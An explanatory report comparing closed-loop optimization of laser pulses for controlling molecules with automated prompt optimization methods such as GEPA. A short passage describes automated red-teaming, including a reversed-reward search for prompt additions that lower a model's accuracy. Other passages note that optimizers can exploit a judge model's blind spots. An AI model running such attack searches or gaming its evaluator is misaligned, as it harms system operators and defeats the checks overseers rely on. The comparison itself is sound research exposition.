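# Closed-loop black-box optimization of inputs to opaque systems, from laser control of molecules to language-model prompts

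## The parts of the loop and what each one assumes

Closed-loop black-box optimization is a method for controlling a system whose behavior is too complicated to calculate. A computer program tries an input, measures how much of the wanted result it produces, and closes the loop by using that measurement to choose the next input. The system is a black box because the program works only with its inputs and outputs. Physicists and chemists have controlled molecules with laser pulses this way since the late 1990s. Programmers now use the same method on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to find instructions that make a model better at a task or inputs that make it misbehave.

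### One cycle

A laser experiment is the clearest example of one turn of the loop. An ultrashort laser pulse is a mixture of many colors of light. A pulse shaper spreads the colors out, adjusts the strength and phase (roughly, the timing) of each, and recombines them, so one laser can produce many different pulses. Chemistry World's *Scientists reveal how genetic algorithms help lasers selectively cleave chemical bonds* describes a simple version, in which the apparatus splits a pulse into, say, 100 frequencies, sets each to one of 50 intensities, and fires the result at the molecule. If the pulse does something useful, such as exciting a chosen bond, the computer stores the settings, then alters them slightly or combines them with those of another successful pulse. It discards the settings of pulses that achieve nothing.

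In *Coherent control using adaptive learning algorithms*, Pearson, White and colleagues describe a working apparatus. It tested pulses in generations of 60, starting with a random one. Each pulse hit the sample and received a single score. A genetic algorithm then produced the next generation. Pulses were chosen as parents with probability proportional to their scores, children combined stretches of settings from two parents or received random changes, and a few of the best pulses carried over unchanged. The shaper set the strength and phase of 100 frequency components to 8-bit precision, which allows 2^1600 different pulses (a 482-digit number), of which 100 generations would test 6,000.

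With a language model, the settings are words. A program puts an instruction, called a prompt, in front of a batch of questions, counts the correct answers, rewrites the prompt and keeps the new version if it scores better. *ExecTune* (2026) lists several methods that improve prompts by this kind of trial and error without changing the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training).

### Input, yield and budget

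In this report, u is the control input, meaning everything the search is allowed to change, and J(u) is the yield, the number the search is meant to increase. Müller, Calarco and Motzoi (2026), in *Quantum Control*, also use J for what physicists call the figure of merit.

A single trial rarely gives J(u) itself. Laser pulses vary from shot to shot, detectors are noisy, and a language model can answer the same question differently twice. So the yield is an average:

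J(u) = E[r(u, ξ)]

Here r is the result of one trial, ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for everything about the trial that the experimenter does not set, and E is the average over all possible values of ξ. In practice the experimenter averages the results of n trials. This average typically differs from the true J(u) by σ/√n, where σ is the spread of individual results. If a prompt gets half of all possible questions right, a test on 100 independent questions will typically be off by five percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 questions.

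The query budget, B, caps the total number of trials, so measuring each candidate more precisely leaves fewer trials for exploring others. A budget of 2,000 trials allows 20 candidate prompts to be tested on 100 questions each, or 80 candidates on 25 questions each with twice the error. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the prompt optimizer of that name, defines the problem as finding the prompts with the highest expected score on new cases using at most B rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system plus its scoring. The optimizer used most of its budget to score candidates and decide which to keep, and only a minority for the runs it learned from.

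The search algorithm is the rule that turns past results into the next u. Every such rule assumes that past results carry information about untried inputs. If the yield varied randomly from each pulse to its neighbor, Pearson's genetic algorithm would do no better than choosing pulses at random. The usual picture is a landscape in which J(u) is the height of the ground at each possible input u and the search is a climber in fog.

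The last part is the target behavior, which is what the experimenter actually wants. The yield is only a proxy for it. *Control of quantum phenomena* (Brif, Chakrabarti and Rabitz, 2009) describes early experiments whose target was the shortest possible laser pulse. The experimenters sent each pulse through a crystal that doubles the frequency of some of the light, and used the amount of converted light as the yield. This works because, among pulses of fixed energy, the shortest is the most intense and converts best. If the search could also raise the energy, it could get more converted light from a pulse that was no shorter. This risk is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody optimizes it.

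### Letting the molecule do the calculation

The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of motion in quantum mechanics, determines how a molecule responds to light, so a physicist could in principle compute the right pulse without trials. But the work of solving the equation grows exponentially with the number of particles (Walmsley and Rabitz, 2003, *Quantum Physics Under Control*). A good pulse also relies on interference effects that can depend on the smallest details of the molecule, and for most molecules nobody knows those details well enough. The best pulse for a model of the molecule is therefore generally not the best pulse for the molecule itself.

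In their 1992 paper "Teaching lasers to control molecules", Richard Judson and Herschel Rabitz proposed getting around this by using the molecule itself in place of the computer. A molecule's response to a pulse is already the solution to its own Schrödinger equation, with every detail included. The experimenter only has to measure the relevant part with a detector and pass the reading to the algorithm, which needs no knowledge of chemistry. Princeton University's *Rabitz pioneers 'editing' technique for molecules* puts the time for one such experiment at about a thousandth of a second. Walmsley and Rabitz observe that the experiment is often both faster and more reliable than the simulation, whereas engineers usually simulate first because tests are expensive.

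The 1992 paper was theoretical. A follow-up, *Teaching lasers to control molecules in the presence of laboratory field uncertainty* (1993), added laboratory errors to two worked examples and still found the method potentially feasible. Brif and colleagues date the first experiment to 1997.

The alternative, which physicists call open-loop optimization, is to compute the pulse from a model and send it to the device only at the end. According to Müller and colleagues, the difficulty with open-loop work is that it needs a very accurate model, including of the control electronics, while the difficulty with closed-loop work is judging each pulse through a noisy readout. Closed loops also need more measurements, and *Adaptive Reconstruction of Bosonic Quantum States* (2026) weighs this drawback against their tolerance of drift, noise and modelling mistakes. Where a good model exists, the extra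 measurements may not be worthwhile. In nuclear magnetic resonance, where radio pulses steer the spins of atomic nuclei, Brif and colleagues report that computed pulses work quite well.

The case for optimizing without a model of the system is slightly different when the system is itself a language model. Its owner knows every parameter exactly, whereas no chemist knows a large molecule that well. The owner still cannot tell from the parameters which prompt will do best, because the only general way to learn what a language model will output is to run it. The owner can at least compute how small changes inside the model would affect the result. A customer who pays by the query usually cannot, and so has to rely on the closed loop.

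### Correcting the next trial or the present one

In engineering, "closed loop" can also mean real-time feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room and corrects the heating of that same room while it warms. In the learning loop of Judson and Rabitz, the pulse is over before the correction begins, and the correction applies to the next sample.

The difference between the learning loop and real-time control is large for quantum systems, because measuring a quantum system disturbs it. A real-time controller has to account for the disturbance from its own measurements, while the learning loop avoids the problem by starting each cycle with fresh molecules in the same initial state. Speed also limits real-time control, since many molecular events finish before ordinary electronics can respond. In *All You Need is Amplifier*, Bondar (2026) proposes a real-time scheme that uses optical feedback.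 A controller continuously corrects a simple pulse according to the mismatch between two systems' responses, instead of using a waveform designed beforehand.

Language models have a counterpart to this. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a controller that adjusts a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each word, as the model generates text. This requires access to the inside of the model, so it falls outside black-box search. The same paper classes prompting as akin to open-loop control. That description fits the use of a finished prompt, which, like a finished laser pulse, runs without correction. The search for the prompt is still closed-loop, because it uses feedback across many trials.

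### Lasers, prompts and attacks side by side

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures, and automated red-teaming uses a program to search for attacks. The loop needs very little change to do this. In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward, so that the optimizer searched for distracting additions to the prompt that lowered a model's score on mathematics problems instead of raising it.

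Several authors have noted some of these similarities. *BCL* (2026) observes that control theory and black-box optimization both steer systems through inputs and outputs alone, but adds that evolutionary prompt search lacks a systematic grounding in control theory. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, review prompt optimization as one of several ways to control a model. Russell and Rabitz (2016), in *Common Foundations of Optimal Control Across the Sciences*, compare yield landscapes in quantum physics, chemistry and biological evolution, but do not cover language models. The row-by-row comparison below goes further than any of these works, but it is an analogy, not an established result.

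| | Laser control of molecules | Prompt optimization | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control input | Strength and phase of each color in a pulse | Text of an instruction | Text of an attack, or an addition to an ordinary prompt |
| System | A sample of molecules | A language model, sometimes with tools attached | The language model under attack |
| Yield | Amount of a reaction product, or of emitted light | Average score on test questions | Share of attempts that produce a failure |
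| Who measures it | A physical detector | An answer key, a test program or a judge | Often a judge; an answer key if the failure is a wrong answer |
| Search method | Mostly genetic algorithms | Often a second language model that rewrites the best prompts so far | Similar methods with the reward reversed |
| Cost of a trial | Milliseconds on fast equipment, after an expensive setup | At least one model run, plus scoring | At least one model run, plus scoring |

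A prompt search has to work with far fewer trials than a fast laser experiment, a difference the last row does not show. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task with one small model. A laser that fires a thousand times a second delivers 7,000 pulses in seven seconds, and even the apparatus of Pearson and colleagues, which fired ten times a second, would need about twelve minutes.

The inputs also differ in kind. Pulse settings are close to continuous, so similar settings give similar pulses, and one of Pearson's breeding rules averages two parents. Prompts can't be averaged this way because text is discrete, and deleting the word "not" can matter more than rewriting a whole paragraph.

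Each laser shot can be a fresh trial, because it can hit new molecules of the same kind. A prompt optimizer, by contrast, usually tests its candidates on the same few dozen or few hundred questions. Repeating those questions averages out the model's randomness but does not correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions. Prompt researchers therefore divide their questions into a selection set, whose scores decide which candidate survives, and a held-out set, which they use only to check the winner.

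Measurement is less reliable on the language side. A detector can give misleading readings, as the crystal example shows, but its errors follow fixed physics. A judge, the model or program that decides whether an output counts as a success, may be a language model with blind spots, and a search for outputs the judge approves can exploit those blind spots. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model rate computer-drawn images from 0 to 100 and optimized the drawings to raise those ratings. Five people then unanimously preferred the optimized images to the unoptimized ones. This is good evidence that the drawings improved, but weaker evidence that the ratings closely track human taste.

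Finally, the same compound under the same conditions will respond next year as it does today, although the laser and its electronics may drift. A language model's owner can replace or retrain it, sometimes without changing the product name. J(u) then becomes a different function, and a prompt's old score may no longer apply.

### One number or the whole record

In Pearson's experiments, the algorithm received one number per pulse, but many prompt optimizers receive more information. GEPA's evaluator returns a score and text, which can include error messages from a failed program or the criteria an answer missed. A language model uses this feedback and the record of the run to infer what probably went wrong and propose a revised prompt. The *optimize_anything* system, from an overlapping team, extends the method from prompts to any text. In its test on competition mathematics, the feedback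 included each problem, the model's reasoning and the correct answer.

This is no longer a pure yield measurement. The search still leaves the model's parameters closed, but it reads a record of how each result came about, and it interprets that record with everything the second model learned in training. Results about searches that know only J(u) do not automatically carry over. And since the feedback can contain correct answers, those answers can find their way into the prompt, which makes a held-out set all the more necessary. (Laser experiments aren't entirely innocent of outside knowledge either: Pearson and colleagues gave their algorithm some breeding rules based on the physics of pulses, such as one that smooths the phases. The measurement itself remained a single number.)

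The extra feedback seems to help. In a prompt-optimization test by Agrawal and colleagues for *optimize_anything*, the search with richer feedback reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 rollouts, while the search with a single score needed about 600. Its final test score was also higher, 86.32 against 82.5. But the richer feedback consisted of sub-scores for different aspects of the answer, so the result shows that several numbers beat one and gives little evidence about full text. A second test, on code for graphics processors, is more relevant to full text because its feedback included compiler errors and details of wrong outputs. With this feedback, 32.3% of the generated programs ran at least 10% faster than the standard version, compared with 12.9% with the score alone. The feedback also included excerpts from the programming manual, so some of that gain may have come from the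 manual rather than the record of what each program did.

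## Steering molecules with shaped laser pulses

Chemists in the 1960s hoped to use lasers to break chosen bonds in a molecule. Each bond vibrates at a characteristic frequency, so it seemed obvious that a laser tuned to that frequency would feed energy into one bond until it broke and leave the others alone. Brif and colleagues report that numerous attempts in the 1970s generally failed. Ben Whitaker of the University of Leeds told Chemistry World that the laser was acting "like an expensive Bunsen burner". A vibrating bond shakes its neighbors, so the energy spreads through the whole molecule before the chosen bond can break. The hot molecule then tends to break at its weakest bond, which usually isn't the one the chemist wanted to cut.

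Interference offered a way around the heating. If light can drive a molecule to the same product by two routes, the quantum waves for those routes can reinforce or cancel each other. In the late 1980s Paul Brumer and Moshe Shapiro proposed using two laser beams and adjusting the phase between them to favor one product. Experiments in the 1990s confirmed the idea, but the balance between products typically shifted by only 15–25%. Other physicists fired two short pulses and adjusted the delay between them. Each of these schemes had only one adjustable parameter, while a shaped pulse has dozens or hundreds and can open many routes at once, which gives much more control.

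### One trial, from laser to detector

Pearson and colleagues used laser pulses that lasted about 100 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). In a typical pulse shaper, a grating sends each color to a different part of a programmable mask. The mask is often a strip of liquid crystal with between 128 and 640 pixels, according to *Quantum Optimal Control Theory* (Werschnik and Gross, 2007). Each pixel delays or dims the color passing through it, and a second grating recombines the colors.

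If all the colors leave together, the pulse is as short and intense as its colors allow. Physicists call this a transform-limited pulse, and it is usually the "unshaped" pulse in comparisons. Delaying some of the colors spreads the same energy over a longer pulse or a train of pulses. Pearson's team often let the algorithm change only the delays, which kept the energy fixed.

The reshaped pulse then hits the sample. In an example from Werschnik and Gross, the sample is a chamber of gas whose molecules have three parts, A–B–C, and the experimenter wants to break the bond between A and B but keep B–C whole. A mass spectrometer sorts the fragments by mass and counts them. The computer scores the pulse by how many B–C fragments it made compared with A–B fragments. The next pulse is then tried with new mask settings on a fresh sample.

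### Breeding better masks

A small invented example shows how the genetic algorithm picks those settings. Suppose the mask has six pixels, each of which can delay its color by 0, 1, 2 or 3 quarters of a wave, and the yield to be maximized is the intensity of the light at one chosen instant. Each pixel can be drawn as one step on a map, east for 0, north for 1, west for 2 and south for 3. The yield is the square of the straight-line distance from start to finish. Six steps in the same direction give 36, the maximum. Steps in opposite directions cancel, as light waves do when they are half a wave apart.

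The first generation has four random masks:

| Mask | Pixel settings | Yield | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 0 0 3 2 3 | 8 | 50% |
| B | 1 3 2 0 0 0 | 4 | 25% |
| C | 2 0 1 1 0 3 | 2 | 12.5% |
| D | 3 1 2 2 0 3 | 2 | 12.5% |

Selection works like a roulette wheel whose slices have the sizes in the last column. Suppose the wheel picks A and B as parents. Crossover swaps a stretch of settings between them. If it swaps their fourth and fifth pixels, the children are 0 0 0 0 0 3, which scores 26, and 1 3 2 3 2 0, which scores 2. The first child combines three matching pixels from A with two from B.

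Mutation then changes a few settings at random. Changing the last pixel of the good child from 3 to 0 raises the score to 36, but changing the second pixel from 0 to 2 instead lowers it to 10. The algorithm carries the best masks over unchanged so that a harmful mutation can't erase them.

In this example, the best setting for the last pixel is 0 when the other five are at 0, but it would be 1 if they were all at 1. In a molecule, the effect of each color depends on the others in much more complicated ways, so nobody can tune each color separately and then add up the results.

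Pearson's team also used the more successful breeding rules more often. A rule earned credit when it produced a pulse better than the best of the previous generation, or an ancestor of such a pulse, and its share of the breeding rose with its credit. No rule's share could fall below 5%, because some rules, such as averaging two parents, did badly early in a run but very well near the end.

They first tested the algorithm on a problem with a known answer, the frequency-doubling crystal. When maximizing the doubled light, the algorithm found nearly the same pulse in the laboratory as in a simulation. They then used it to minimize the doubled light. They had assumed that the best way to weaken the pulse was a chirp, a steady sweep from one end of the color band to the other, but the algorithm found more complicated pulses that produced less doubled light than the strongest simple chirp the shaper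 could make.

### How many pulses there are to try

The toy mask has 4,096 possible settings, few enough to test them all. For a real mask, Werschnik and Gross assume 128 pixels, each with 16 phase settings and 16 strength settings, and calculate 128^32, or about 10^67, possible pulses. The number of pixels should be the exponent, not the base. Each pixel has 16 × 16 = 256 possible settings, and the pixels are independent, so there are 256^128, or about 10^308, possible pulses. They also estimate that fixing the strengths would halve the number, but it would reduce it to its square root, about 10^154.

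Still, these enormous numbers are a poor measure of how hard the search is, because many of the pulses are practically identical. Chemistry World reports that a search typically finds a good pulse within 30 or 40 generations. At 60 pulses per generation, that is roughly 2,000 trials. Rabitz and his colleagues attribute this to a landscape with many good solutions, although whether a search can get trapped before reaching one depends on further assumptions.

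### From a glowing dye to a rearranged molecule

The first adaptive experiment, published in 1997, used a dye called IR125 dissolved in methanol. Light excites the dye molecules, which then glow, so the brightness of the glow indicates how many were excited. *Feedback Quantum Control of Population Transfer* (Bardeen, Yakovlev and colleagues, 1998) describes two searches that defined yield differently, one as the glow divided by the laser power and the other as the glow alone. Each search took about half an hour.

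The two searches found very different pulses. For glow per unit of power, the best pulse was a narrow band of color close to the dye's absorption peak. Any spectroscopist could have predicted this, which is reassuring because the algorithm had no information about absorption. For total glow, the best pulse used the laser's full power and full range of colors, with a strong chirp that put the low frequencies first. Theorists later worked out that a strong pulse of this kind can excite nearly 100% of the molecules. Both searches used the same dye and laser, so the difference came entirely from the choice of yield.

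In 1998 Gustav Gerber's group extended the method from excitation to chemical reactions. They used an iron compound, CpFe(CO)₂Cl, in which an iron atom is bonded to a chlorine atom, two carbon monoxide groups and a ring of five carbon atoms (the Cp). A pulse can knock off just one carbon monoxide or strip the molecule down to iron and chlorine. The group fired pulses at a beam of the molecules, counted both products in a mass spectrometer and used the ratio between them as the yield.

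They first maximized this ratio and then minimized it, moving it between 5:1 and 1:1, so the stripped-down product ranged from one in six of the fragments counted to one in two. Searching in both directions was a useful check against laser drift, which might push the ratio one way but was unlikely to move it both ways as the experimenters chose. The check did not settle which feature of the pulses was responsible, and physicists later argued over whether their shape mattered or only their intensity.

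Robert Levis, Getahun Menkir and Rabitz went further in 2001, using optimized pulses to form a new bond as well as break existing ones. They cut one methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens) off acetone, which has one at each end. With trifluoroacetone, which has fluorine in place of hydrogen at one end, they could favor the release of either end. The most surprising result came from acetophenone, which consists of a benzene ring and a methyl group linked by a carbon monoxide unit. The pulses removed the carbon monoxide and joined the ring to the methyl group, making toluene.

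They used very intense light, around 10^13 watts per square centimeter, which shifts the molecule's energy levels while the pulse is passing and allows reactions that the laser's colors could not otherwise trigger. Such intense light also makes the molecule's response extremely hard to calculate, yet Brif and colleagues say a search of this type usually takes minutes. Rabitz told Princeton University that it was too early to know whether the method would be cheap enough for making chemicals in bulk, though he expected it to be useful in the laboratory.

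Other groups soon applied the same loop outside chemistry. Margaret Murnane, Henry Kapteyn and their co-workers shaped pulses to make atoms emit X-rays about ten times more efficiently. Katsumi Midorikawa's group found pulses for microscopy that cut the bleaching of a fluorescent protein by a factor of four without making it dimmer.

### Getting a score out of half an ion

Most of these experiments had plenty of signal, but Salzmann, Poschinger and colleagues had very little in *Coherent control with shaped femtosecond laser pulses applied to ultracold molecules*. They trapped about ten million rubidium atoms at a ten-thousandth of a degree above absolute zero, where a few of the atoms pair up into molecules. They wanted a shaped pulse that would excite as many of these molecules as possible. A second laser ionized the molecules that were still unexcited, and a detector counted the ions,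 so a better pulse gave a lower count.

Even under the best conditions, the second laser produced an average of only half an ion per pulse. One reading was close to worthless, so the team averaged 128 of them for every candidate. (The 128 pulses came from the detection laser. The shaped pulses arrived 80 million times a second, so millions of them hit the cloud between one reading and the next.)

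Even after averaging over 128 pulses, each candidate's score had an error of at least 12%. At half an ion per pulse, 128 pulses give 64 ions, and random counts typically vary by about the square root of their size, here 8. The entire search lowered the signal by only about 30%. The detection laser fired 15 times a second, so one candidate took about 8.5 seconds, a generation of 31 took more than four minutes, and the 20 generations took about an hour and a half. Halving the error would have taken four times as many pulses, or about six hours.

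The team also simplified the search by allowing only pulses with up to eleven narrow peaks in their spectrum. The algorithm could move the peaks, change their heights and adjust the phases. The best pulses excited on average 25% more molecules than unshaped pulses of the same energy. Matching the energy matters because a stronger pulse would have excited more molecules even without shaping. Salzmann and colleagues think the gain came from peaks at frequencies the molecules absorb well. Two successive runs reached similar yields with peaks that only partly coincided, so each run had found one of several good solutions.

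They also blocked the colors that single rubidium atoms absorb. Light of those colors pushes atoms out of the trap, and fewer atoms means fewer molecules. Otherwise, the algorithm might have lowered the ion count by emptying the trap rather than by exciting molecules.

Averaging can't remove slow drift, but ordering the measurements carefully can reduce its effect. Gregoric, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum control via a genetic algorithm of the field ionization pathway*, also worked with cold rubidium, but they shaped an electric field instead of light. They excited an electron in each atom to a distant, loosely bound orbit, then raised the field until the electron came off. They wanted the electrons to reach the detector within a chosen window of time. Each generation had 100 pulses, each pulse had 300 adjustable voltages, and each score averaged 10 shots. The team interleaved the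 shots of different pulses so that a slow change in the equipment would affect them all about equally.

In one search, the share of the signal inside the window rose from 8.3% to 50.6% over 100 generations, and with a later window it rose from 4.4% to 52.0%. The physics is well understood, and the team could simulate it. But the electron passes through several hundred near-crossings of energy levels on its way out, and there is no efficient way to work backward from the desired signal to the voltages. A closed loop can therefore be useful even when a good model exists.

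### What the loop saves, and what slows it down

The experimenter needs neither a model of the molecule nor exact knowledge of the pulse the shaper is producing. Brif and colleagues point out that a list of the mask settings is enough. This is very convenient, because measuring a complicated femtosecond pulse is a difficult experiment in itself.

The loop also accounts for the limits of the equipment automatically, because it tests only pulses that the apparatus can produce. A calculated pulse may require colors the laser doesn't have or finer steps than the mask can make. However, the best settings the loop finds are specific to that apparatus, and would produce a different result on a laser with a slightly different starting pulse.

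Brif and colleagues also argue that the search favors pulses that tolerate noise. If a pulse works only when every setting is exact, small fluctuations will spoil it on most shots, and the algorithm will discard it because its average result is poor. This argument is convincing if the algorithm measures each pulse over enough shots. With too few, a fragile pulse can score well by chance. Averaging also can't select for tolerance to disturbances that never occurred during the search.

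Speed is the other attraction. Brif and colleagues speak of hundreds or even thousands of experiments per second, but that is the rate of laser shots, and the mask may change more slowly. Liquid-crystal shapers generally refresh only about 50 times a second, according to *Pulse-by-pulse programmable synthesis of ultrafast optical waveforms* (2026). With a laser that fires a thousand times a second, each mask setting therefore lasts for at least 20 shots. The experimenter might as well average the results of those shots, since they take no extra time.

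### Other algorithms and faster shapers

Some pulse-shaping problems can be solved without a genetic algorithm. In 1999 Philip Bucksbaum's group used weak shaped pulses to control the shape of an electron's wave in a cesium atom. In weak light, each color controls one component of the wave almost independently, so the group could correct each color directly from the measured error. They matched the target within two rounds. Making a pulse as short as possible is even simpler, because an instrument can measure how far out of step the colors are, and one correction is often enough.

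For harder problems, many groups use evolution strategies. These are similar to genetic algorithms but rely more on random changes and adjust the size of those changes as they go. Salzmann and colleagues used one for their rubidium molecules. *Multi-Level Evolution Strategies for High-Resolution Black-Box Control* (2020), co-authored by Rabitz, applies them to controls with very fine settings. Fine settings matter because a mask made of separate pixels changes the phase in steps, which create faint copies of the pulse before and after the intended one. Smaller pixels weaken the copies but give the algorithm more settings to search.

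*Adaptive shaping for generation of optical arbitrary waveform* (2020) presents an algorithm that uses the structure of a particular type of shaper, linking points on the wanted pulse to individual shaper elements. The paper reports that the algorithm needs fewer rounds than genetic algorithms or simulated annealing (a search that accepts some worse results early on to avoid getting stuck). It also works without precise knowledge of the incoming pulse or the shaper. The paper suggests using the method with feedback from the electrons that a laser knocks out of a photocathode, the electron source in many particle accelerators.

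Closed loops are now also used on quantum devices, where the noisy readout that Müller and colleagues describe poses much the same problem as the rubidium team's half-ion signal. For lasers, the biggest recent change may be in the shaper. *Pulse-by-pulse programmable synthesis of ultrafast optical waveforms* describes one that can reprogram individual pulses at rates of millions per second. In one test, with a laser firing 19.53 million times a second, it gave neighboring pulses opposite phases. A learning loop built on such a shaper would no longer have to wait for the mask, so its speed would depend on the detector and the computer. That would help most where each shot gives a strong signal. It would have helped little in the ultracold rubidium experiment, where the delay came from waiting for ions.

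## Optimizing a prompt for a task score

A prompt optimizer runs the same loop as the laser experiments, without changing the model's parameters, but it has to produce new candidates differently. Any random change to a pulse shaper's mask gives another pulse, but randomly changing the letters of a prompt usually gives gibberish, so most prompt optimizers use a language model to write the candidates.

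### From lists of scores to written feedback

APE (2022) showed a language model some solved examples, asked it for instructions that would produce those answers, and kept the instruction that scored best. OPRO (2023) gave the model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder (both 2023) were genetic algorithms in which a language model mutated the prompts, so the new prompts were still readable text.

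MIPROv2 (2024) also searches for worked examples to include in the prompt. According to *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), it collects examples from runs in which the model succeeded, proposes several instructions, and looks for the best combination of instruction and examples. It chooses which combination to test next using Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of what has scored well so far.

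These methods learn mainly from scores. Other methods ask a language model to criticize the wrong answers and then rewrite the prompt to fix them. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines this criticism with a genetic algorithm's pool of candidate prompts.

### One cycle of GEPA

GEPA first splits the training questions into a set that supplies feedback for rewriting and a selection set. It then scores the starting prompt on every question in the selection set and adds the prompt to the pool.

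Suppose that after a few cycles the pool holds three prompts, and the selection set has six arithmetic problems. The scores below are invented, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Prompt | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Total | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting prompt) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4/7 |
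| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3/7 |

For each question, GEPA finds the prompts with the best score, including ties. It then drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every question, so B eliminates A. B has the best score on four questions and C on three, so B gets four slices of the roulette wheel and C gets three. In Pearson's laser experiment the slices depended on each pulse's overall score, but here they depend on how many questions a prompt scores best on.

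Say the wheel lands on C, the only prompt with an instruction to convert all units first. GEPA runs C on three of the feedback questions and gets one right. The second language model reads the record of the three attempts and finds that both wrong answers came from rounding too early. It then writes a new prompt, D, which keeps the rule about units and adds one about rounding.

D gets two of the same three questions right. Since this beats C, GEPA scores D on the whole selection set, where D solves everything except Q4. D joins the pool with a total of 5, the highest so far. C drops out of the draw because D does at least as well on every question, while B stays in because only B solves Q4. The cycle repeats until the rollouts run out, and GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest average score.

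A search that always rewrote the highest-scoring prompt would have kept working on B and would have had to rediscover the rule about units. Agrawal and colleagues tested this alternative on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the best four. On one task, always rewriting the best prompt lowered the score from 36.9 without optimization to 30.4.

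Per-question winners aren't always needed, however. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) traces a complete GEPA run on competition mathematics. The starting prompt scored 0.859 on the selection set, its child 0.868 and its grandchild 0.919. A later prompt scored 0.912 and stayed in the pool because it did better on some questions, but the grandchild still won.

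A rewrite can pass the quick test on a few questions and still do worse than its parent on the full selection set, as Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA*. Even a good rewrite usually makes some correct answers wrong while fixing others. In one mathematics test by Giummarra and colleagues with 250 held-out questions, GEPA's final prompt fixed 22 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong.

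Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, showed the optimizer which answers each revision fixed or broke. Fewer answers then changed from one revision to the next, but accuracy on new questions did not improve. The evidence is therefore stronger for using per-question records to choose parent prompts than for using them as feedback for rewriting.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

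Reinforcement learning, the usual way to improve a model by trial and error, changes the model's parameters. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a popular version called GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. The six tasks included mathematics, fact-checking and following detailed instructions. With its original prompts, Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2. GRPO raised this to 48.9, MIPROv2 to 47.8 and GEPA to 54.9.

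GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task, while GEPA used 3,936 on average, about a sixth as many. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" comes from the instruction-following task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts but ran for 3,593 in total. The figure is a fair measure of how quickly GEPA found a good prompt, but a user can't know in advance when to stop.

GRPO scored 38 on AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GEPA scored 32. GEPA's largest advantage was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, where it scored 62.3 to GRPO's 43.3. In this version of the task, the model had to write its own search queries, and the starting prompt for the second search was one line listing the inputs and the output. GEPA replaced that line with dozens, including advice that the second search should look for whatever the first missed,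 because the first often covers only one of the things a question mentions. A language model can work out advice like this by reading a few failed searches, whereas GRPO uses only information about which attempts scored well.

With the stronger GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2 and MIPROv2 to 58.7. GEPA was not compared with reinforcement learning on this model, whose parameters are not public.

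### What produces the gains

The popular explanation of the rewriting methods, an analogy with gradients, is mostly wrong. In ordinary machine learning, a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. By analogy, a "textual gradient" is a written criticism that describes how to change a prompt. The optimizer queries a model for how an answer should change, then for how the prompt should change to produce the revised answer, and finally for the new prompt.

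*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the analogy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operations, and Web of Lies, a logic puzzle in which characters accuse each other of lying and the model has to work out who is truthful. Each search ran for ten rounds of three questions. In the "naive" version, every new prompt replaced the old one. In the "validated" version, the optimizer wrote three variants per round and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on a selection set of 50 questions. Each naive version was run 30 times, and each validated version, which cost far more, was run 5 times.

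If criticism worked like a gradient, criticism based on wrong answers should push the prompt in the wrong direction. When the team replaced the correct answers in the feedback with incorrect ones, accuracy did not fall significantly in any of 12 comparisons across the three tasks. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy for the naive searches in Web of Lies (p = 0.0022 with a single rewriting request and p < 0.0001 with the full chain of questions), but not in the other tasks. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.

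The chain of questions also mattered little. Replacing it with a single request for a better prompt made a significant difference only for the naive searches in Web of Lies, where the full chain did better (p = 0.0037). For the science questions, just asking a model to improve the prompt, without showing it any questions or answers, produced a significant improvement (p ≈ 0.00001).

It is less clear whether testing helps. Validated selection did not significantly beat naive selection in any of the 24 main comparisons. But each comparison had five validated runs and only an 18% chance of detecting even a large effect, so these results are weak evidence that testing doesn't help.

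Testing did help in a follow-up on Web of Lies in which a second model criticized the answers (p < 0.0001). The team repeated this setup with 40 naive runs and 15 runs for each number of variants from one to five. Writing and testing five variants per round clearly beat naive selection (p = 0.0014), while testing a single variant did not (p = 0.44). Accuracy tended to rise with the number of variants, although the correlation was weak (τ = 0.246, p = 0.0025). The benefit in this setup therefore came mainly from having more prompts to choose from, not from rejecting bad ones. However, this result comes from one setup that the team picked because its gain was unusually large, and the five-variant searches also used more trials.

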